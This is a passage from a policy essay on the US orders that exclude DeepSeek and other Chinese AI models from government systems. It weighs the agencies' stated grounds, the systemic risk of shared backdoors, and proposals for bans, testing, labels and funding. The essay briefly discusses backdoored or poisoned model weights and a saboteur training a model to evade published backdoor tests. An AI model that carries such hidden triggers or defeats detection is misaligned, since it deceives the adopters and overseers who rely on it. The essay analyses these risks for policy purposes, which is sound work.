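DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the law that the appeals court applied to Anthropic. A council of officials from several agencies studies suppliers and recommends action. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue exclusion and removal orders for civilian agencies, the defense secretary for military systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. These orders bar a supplier's products from government purchases and systems. The supplier has 30 days to answer a recommendation and can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of notice of an order. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law to the Kaspersky directive. Officials issued the first order only in September 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity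 company.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the DeepSeek order, No. 2026-01, on 24 July, and it took effect immediately. It became public on 19 October, a day before its publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) takes 24 July from the order's cover, and several other accounts give the same date.

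Reports also differ on the deadline for requesting exceptions. CyberScoop writes that agencies must apply 60 days in advance. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) and EconoTimes say agencies had to apply within 60 days of the order's issuance. If the second version is right, the window closed on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public learned of the order, and a supplier that first read about it in October was too late to ask its agency to apply.

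An agency that wants an exception has to say which product it needs and why, and describe what else it will do to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, then approves or refuses the request. This differs from an ordinary authority to operate, because an agency that wants to keep using DeepSeek can no longer accept the risk on its own.

The order probably changes little for DeepSeek's website and app. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports that the Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and that the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it. There was also little demand for it. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reports that the Department of Agriculture recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek in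 about five months.

More importantly, agencies must now also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This requirement almost certainly covers a search tool that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server, and probably covers R1 1776, which Perplexity made by retraining DeepSeek-R1. It is less clear whether it covers a model with an unrelated base that was trained on DeepSeek's answers, or an accounting program in which DeepSeek wrote one function. The law firm Wiley tells contractors to look for anything "created using DeepSeek", which could include the accounting program (*DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors*, The Legal 500, 2026).

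Contractors have to do most of this searching. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, explains that a standard contract clause requires them to check a government website for new orders at least every three months and also binds their subcontractors. If an order might affect them, they have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into what they have supplied. Wiley adds that the inquiry covers products used in carrying out the contract, and that a contractor who finds a product covered by an order must report it within three business days.

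If the payments company processed fees for a civilian agency and its programmers had used DeepSeek to write part of that service, the company would have to find out which part. It might not be able to if the programmers had not labelled the code DeepSeek wrote.

Until agencies have removed everything, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep fuller logs, restrict the export of data and flag unusual activity. These measures would help catch a model or app that sends data out, but they wouldn't help find insecure code that DeepSeek has already written.

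The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), neither order includes reasons, and the order for civilian agencies is broader because it also covers products developed using DeepSeek implementations. A military supplier could therefore face a narrower rule than a company that sells to the Department of Agriculture.

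None of these orders covers Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi. An agency could replace DeepSeek with Kimi and still comply, although Moonshot is subject to the same Chinese laws. In a July contracting memo, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) told its staff to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company, with a stated exception. The memo affects offices that want to sign a contract with Alibaba, but it does less to stop a supplier from using Qwen, because downloading the model doesn't require a contract with Alibaba.

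### Do the government's reasons apply to self-hosted weights?

IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists most of the grounds DHS gave for its order, and MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* adds the last one in this table.

| Ground | DeepSeek's own app or service | Weights on the adopter's server |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek keeps data in China, where the authorities can demand it | Applies | Does not apply |
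| Creating an account hands over personal data and may allow tracking | Applies | Does not apply, because there is no account |
| Prompts could carry sensitive data to China | Applies | Applies only if the model has tool access and an open network |
| China could combine this data with public information to produce intelligence | Applies | Does not apply without the data |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | DHS cites flaws in the iPhone app | Could apply, but flaws in an app are no evidence about weights |
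| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Applies | Applies |

Four of the six grounds concern data sent to China, which self-hosting largely prevents. Only the last clearly applies to the weights. The fifth could be the most serious, but the evidence for it concerns DeepSeek's iPhone app. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* identifies the source as the security firm NowSecure, which examined the app. EconoTimes notes that DHS does not claim that anyone breached federal data.

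The order therefore covers more than its reasons support. DHS could still defend it on practical grounds. An agency that buys a chatbot from a small supplier may not be able to tell whether the chatbot runs a local copy of DeepSeek or sends every question to China, and if both are banned, the agency doesn't have to find out. The government also gives up little, because it can afford American models. Neither reason applies to an adopter who can check where her model runs, so the manager should not treat the order as evidence of a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights.

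### Why a government may refuse what a company accepts

A government also has to consider what happens when many organisations make the same choice. In the earlier example, the payments company expected its coding model to save $400,000 a year and faced a 0.02% chance each year of losing $400 million to sabotage. The expected loss was $80,000 a year, so using the model made sense.

Now suppose the same figures apply to 100 such companies. If they all use unrelated models, at least one company will be sabotaged in about one year in 50, and customers can move to the others. If they all use the same model, and an attacker can set off the same backdoor everywhere at once, sabotage will happen in only one year in 5,000, but all 100 companies will fail together.

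The average number of failures is the same in both cases, 0.02 a year. If the damage just added up, the expected loss for the whole industry would also be the same, $8 million a year, against benefits of $40 million. But when every payment company fails at once, shops cannot take cards or switch to another company. If that cost $400 billion, ten times the sum of the separate losses, the expected loss would be $80 million a year, twice the benefits. The country would then be worse off even though each manager had calculated correctly for her own company.

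These figures are invented, and real companies would not all fail together. They use different programming languages, checks and permissions, so a backdoor that ruined one might do nothing at another. With these figures, the shared model stops being worthwhile only if failing together is more than five times as bad as failing separately.

If the companies split evenly among four unrelated models, one backdoor could hit only 25 of them. The industry might cope with that, and it would not have to give up Chinese models. But four Chinese models might not count as unrelated, because one government could pressure all four developers. Switching everyone to one American model would not solve the problem either. When the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, every customer lost it on the same day.

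Companies also don't bear the whole loss. A company with $100 million of capital cannot pay for $400 million of damage, so its merchants, their customers or the taxpayer will cover the rest. If its owners count only the $100 million they can lose, they will tolerate a 10% chance of a backdoor in the coding model instead of 2.5%. A government could reduce this problem without mentioning China by making companies insure against the damage or hold more capital.

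Dependence is harder to notice. If another 5% of the industry adopted the same model every quarter, no single quarter would look alarming, but after three years 60% would use it. One company may be able to replace its model within six months, but sixty companies doing so at once would compete for the same engineers, chips and substitute models. A regulator can detect this growing dependence only by tracking which companies use which models, which nobody currently does.

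### Removing Chinese models from sensitive systems

The House committees' November 2026 report recommends removing Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. It also recommends a list of the AI models inside products.

The case for a ban is good for systems that operate power grids and similar infrastructure, because no current audit could bring the risk low enough when the developer is under real suspicion. The benefit to the operator is also small compared with the harm a blackout would do to everyone else. A rule covering all Chinese developers would stop an agency from replacing DeepSeek with Kimi, another Chinese model.

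The rule's effect on the payments company would depend on which functions count as sensitive. The American government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and the company belongs to one of them, financial services. If only the code that moves merchants' money counted as sensitive, the rule would change little for the company, because the manager would probably choose an American model for that code anyway. If customer support also counted, the company would have to give up using a Chinese model for work where it could tolerate the risk.

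The committees' list may be more useful than their ban. A ban on Chinese models does nothing about a product whose supplier has hidden its base model, as Anysphere did when it first announced Composer 2. If the list were required, a supplier that left out a model would at least be making a false statement, and a customer or prosecutor could hold it responsible. Regulators could also use the list to see how many banks depend on one model, and companies could use it to find their copies if someone proved that a model had a backdoor. The list would have to cover American models too, since a bank can depend too heavily on any model.

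FedScoop reports that the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, would have created a registry of AI systems from rival states, with a way for a system to get off it. Letting developers get a system removed by publishing its training data would give them a reason to publish, but nobody could meet a requirement to prove that a model has no backdoor.

### Testing every model to the same standard

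Just Security argues for regulating Chinese models instead of banning them, using standard tests that apply to models from any country. Poisoned web text, careless training and agent hijacking can affect American models as easily as Chinese ones, and a rule based on nationality would miss these problems in American models. Common tests would also save small companies the cost of commissioning their own.

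These standards would be most useful for problems that tests can already measure. A regulator could require that an agent resist a certain share of hijacking attempts, or that a model's code be no less secure for one kind of customer than for another. Testing for the second requirement might have revealed the differences that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen found, if the testers had varied the right condition.

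A pass would be much weaker evidence against deliberate backdoors. If the government published the test, a capable saboteur could train a model to evade it, as Khilar did with a published detection method. If the government kept the test secret, adopters could not judge how strong that evidence was.

Passing a neutral test doesn't make developers equally trustworthy. If the manager thought a backdoor was ten times as likely in the Chinese model as in the American one, she would still think so after both passed. This difference hardly matters for summarising public documents, but for a power grid, a government could reasonably require the test and also exclude the Chinese model.

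### Duties for the sites that share models

Another proposal, in the online defence publication War on the Rocks, would put duties on the platforms that host models. Most of the millions of people who download models use a small number of sites, so a rule for a site such as Hugging Face could reach far more adopters than inspecting companies one by one.

A platform could confirm who uploaded a file, publish its hash, record which model each derivative came from and refuse formats that can run commands. Warning adopters may be its most valuable duty. Moonshot doesn't know who downloaded Kimi, but a platform could let adopters register for security notices and contact them if researchers found a trigger. That wouldn't recall the weights, but it could help companies stop using the model sooner after a discovery.

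The same platform could do little about a backdoor from the original developer, because it has no better way of searching the weights than anyone else. Strict duties could also push users towards sites that ignore American rules, or towards copying files directly from one another. Small sites run by volunteers might close because they could not afford the checks. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a verified record of where derivatives come from, but less so for compulsory scans that would give most models a clean result whatever they contained.

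### Labels and ratings

Fedasiuk and another commentator, Abbass, propose labels or ratings that would help buyers decide which models to use and for what. These would leave the choice to buyers and cost little. A customer who bought Composer 2 on the day it launched could have learned from a label that it was based on Kimi.

Governments could rate a model separately for each use, which would fit the risk better than a single verdict on the model. A rating would be useful only if it listed the permissions it was based on and expired when an adopter gave the model another tool.

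Labels inform buyers but don't change their incentives. A company can understand a warning and still choose the cheap model if most of the loss from a failure would fall on other people. Labels might also mislead. Many buyers would take "made in the United States" as a sign that someone had checked the model, even though the label wouldn't show whether the training data had been poisoned. A label that named the base model, the later trainers and the tests performed would be less likely to give that impression than a flag or a coloured badge.

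### Paying for an alternative

The House committees also want public support for American open-weight models, and Uren supports the idea in Lawfare. If companies use Chinese models because nothing else offers the same combination of price, quality and control, a good American substitute removes that reason. A substitute also works where American bans don't apply. A bank in Brazil doesn't have to follow an American rule about Chinese models, but may still choose an American model if it does the job better.

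Public money would be most useful for large models. Inkling 2 Mini already matches a Qwen model of similar size on one general index, so funding another small model might add little. The gap is wider among large models, and closing it would be expensive. A single grant would not give companies an alternative they could rely on, because a model that led on release could be out of date within a year.

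Publishing stronger American weights is also dangerous, because anyone could download them, including the attackers Amodei worries about, and the government could not take them back. Public support could also create the concentration described above if every agency and bank adopted the one approved model. The government could reduce that risk by funding several developers with separate training data, and it could require them to publish the data in return for the money. Auditors would then have the evidence that helped most in the experiment on secret loyalties. No Chinese developer currently provides that evidence with its weights.

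### Could a government ban the models for everyone?

In the United States, a ban on all private use would face constitutional objections that a purchasing rule avoids. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That argument is harder to make for weights, since people can't read them the way they read code, but researchers do publish and study them to learn how models work. Americans also have some right to receive material from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request in writing the delivery of communist propaganda mailed to them from abroad.

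The government would probably reply by citing the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision to uphold a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. But the court relied on TikTok's collection of data from about 170 million American users, and self-hosted weights send no data to their developer. To defend a ban on such weights, the government would have to argue that they might contain sabotage, without being able to demonstrate any. A court might defer to officials on national security, but the argument would be weaker than the one about TikTok.

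A president who tried to act without Congress would face another obstacle, because the law on emergency economic powers exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A court would have to decide whether model weights are also exempt.

Enforcement would also be difficult. People have already made more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, and anyone with a copy can rename it and pass it on. Inspectors could not find the models on private computers without extraordinary powers.

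This objection is weaker if the purpose is to prevent a shared failure. Large banks and power companies have lawyers, auditors and regulators, and would mostly obey. It would hardly matter if hobbyists disobeyed, because sabotaging their computers wouldn't stop the country's payments. But the same reasoning undermines the case for a general ban. If the danger lies in a few thousand organisations, the government can write a rule that covers only those organisations.

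A general ban would do even less against criminals, who would keep the copies they have. Researchers would lose the models they need to search for backdoors, and companies under attack would lose a tool like the one Hugging Face used. FedScoop reports that the need for research exceptions had already complicated narrower efforts to ban DeepSeek within government.

### Other governments, and China's response

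Other governments acted earlier, mostly against DeepSeek's hosted service. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on government computers in February 2025 because they feared data leaks, the Korea Times reports. DeepSeek also suspended new downloads of its app there that month at the request of the country's privacy regulator, and restored the app in April after changing its privacy policy. A developer can resolve this kind of complaint because a regulator can read the new policy and check where the data go, but the developer has no comparable way to answer a suspicion about its model's weights.

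In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data. The company had claimed that European privacy law did not apply to it. Such an order does not affect an Italian company that runs the weights on its own machines, because DeepSeek then has no data to process.

Australia went further in February 2025, when it told government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices. This direction and the later American order both covered government systems and left private users free to decide. The American order is unusual in naming other companies' products built with DeepSeek. Japan, by contrast, has helped pay for models built on Chinese ones.

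China objected to the American order the day it was published. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing technology and trade, according to EconoTimes. Her objection is weak for DeepSeek's own service, because the company confirms in its privacy policy that it stores personal data in China. It is stronger against the removal of self-hosted weights, because DHS published almost no evidence to support removing them.

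The Chinese government also treats AI models as a security matter, and its Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls in October. Chinese officials mainly worry about what foreigners could do with these models, while American officials worry that the models could harm the people who use them. Acting on either concern would mean fewer Americans use the best Chinese models.

If China adopts the controls, some of the American debate could become irrelevant, because companies can't download unpublished models whether or not the United States bans them. Companies that had built on older weights would then have no newer version to move to. The American government would have nothing to offer them if it had banned Chinese models without supporting a substitute, or if it had assumed that Chinese developers would keep publishing their best work for free.
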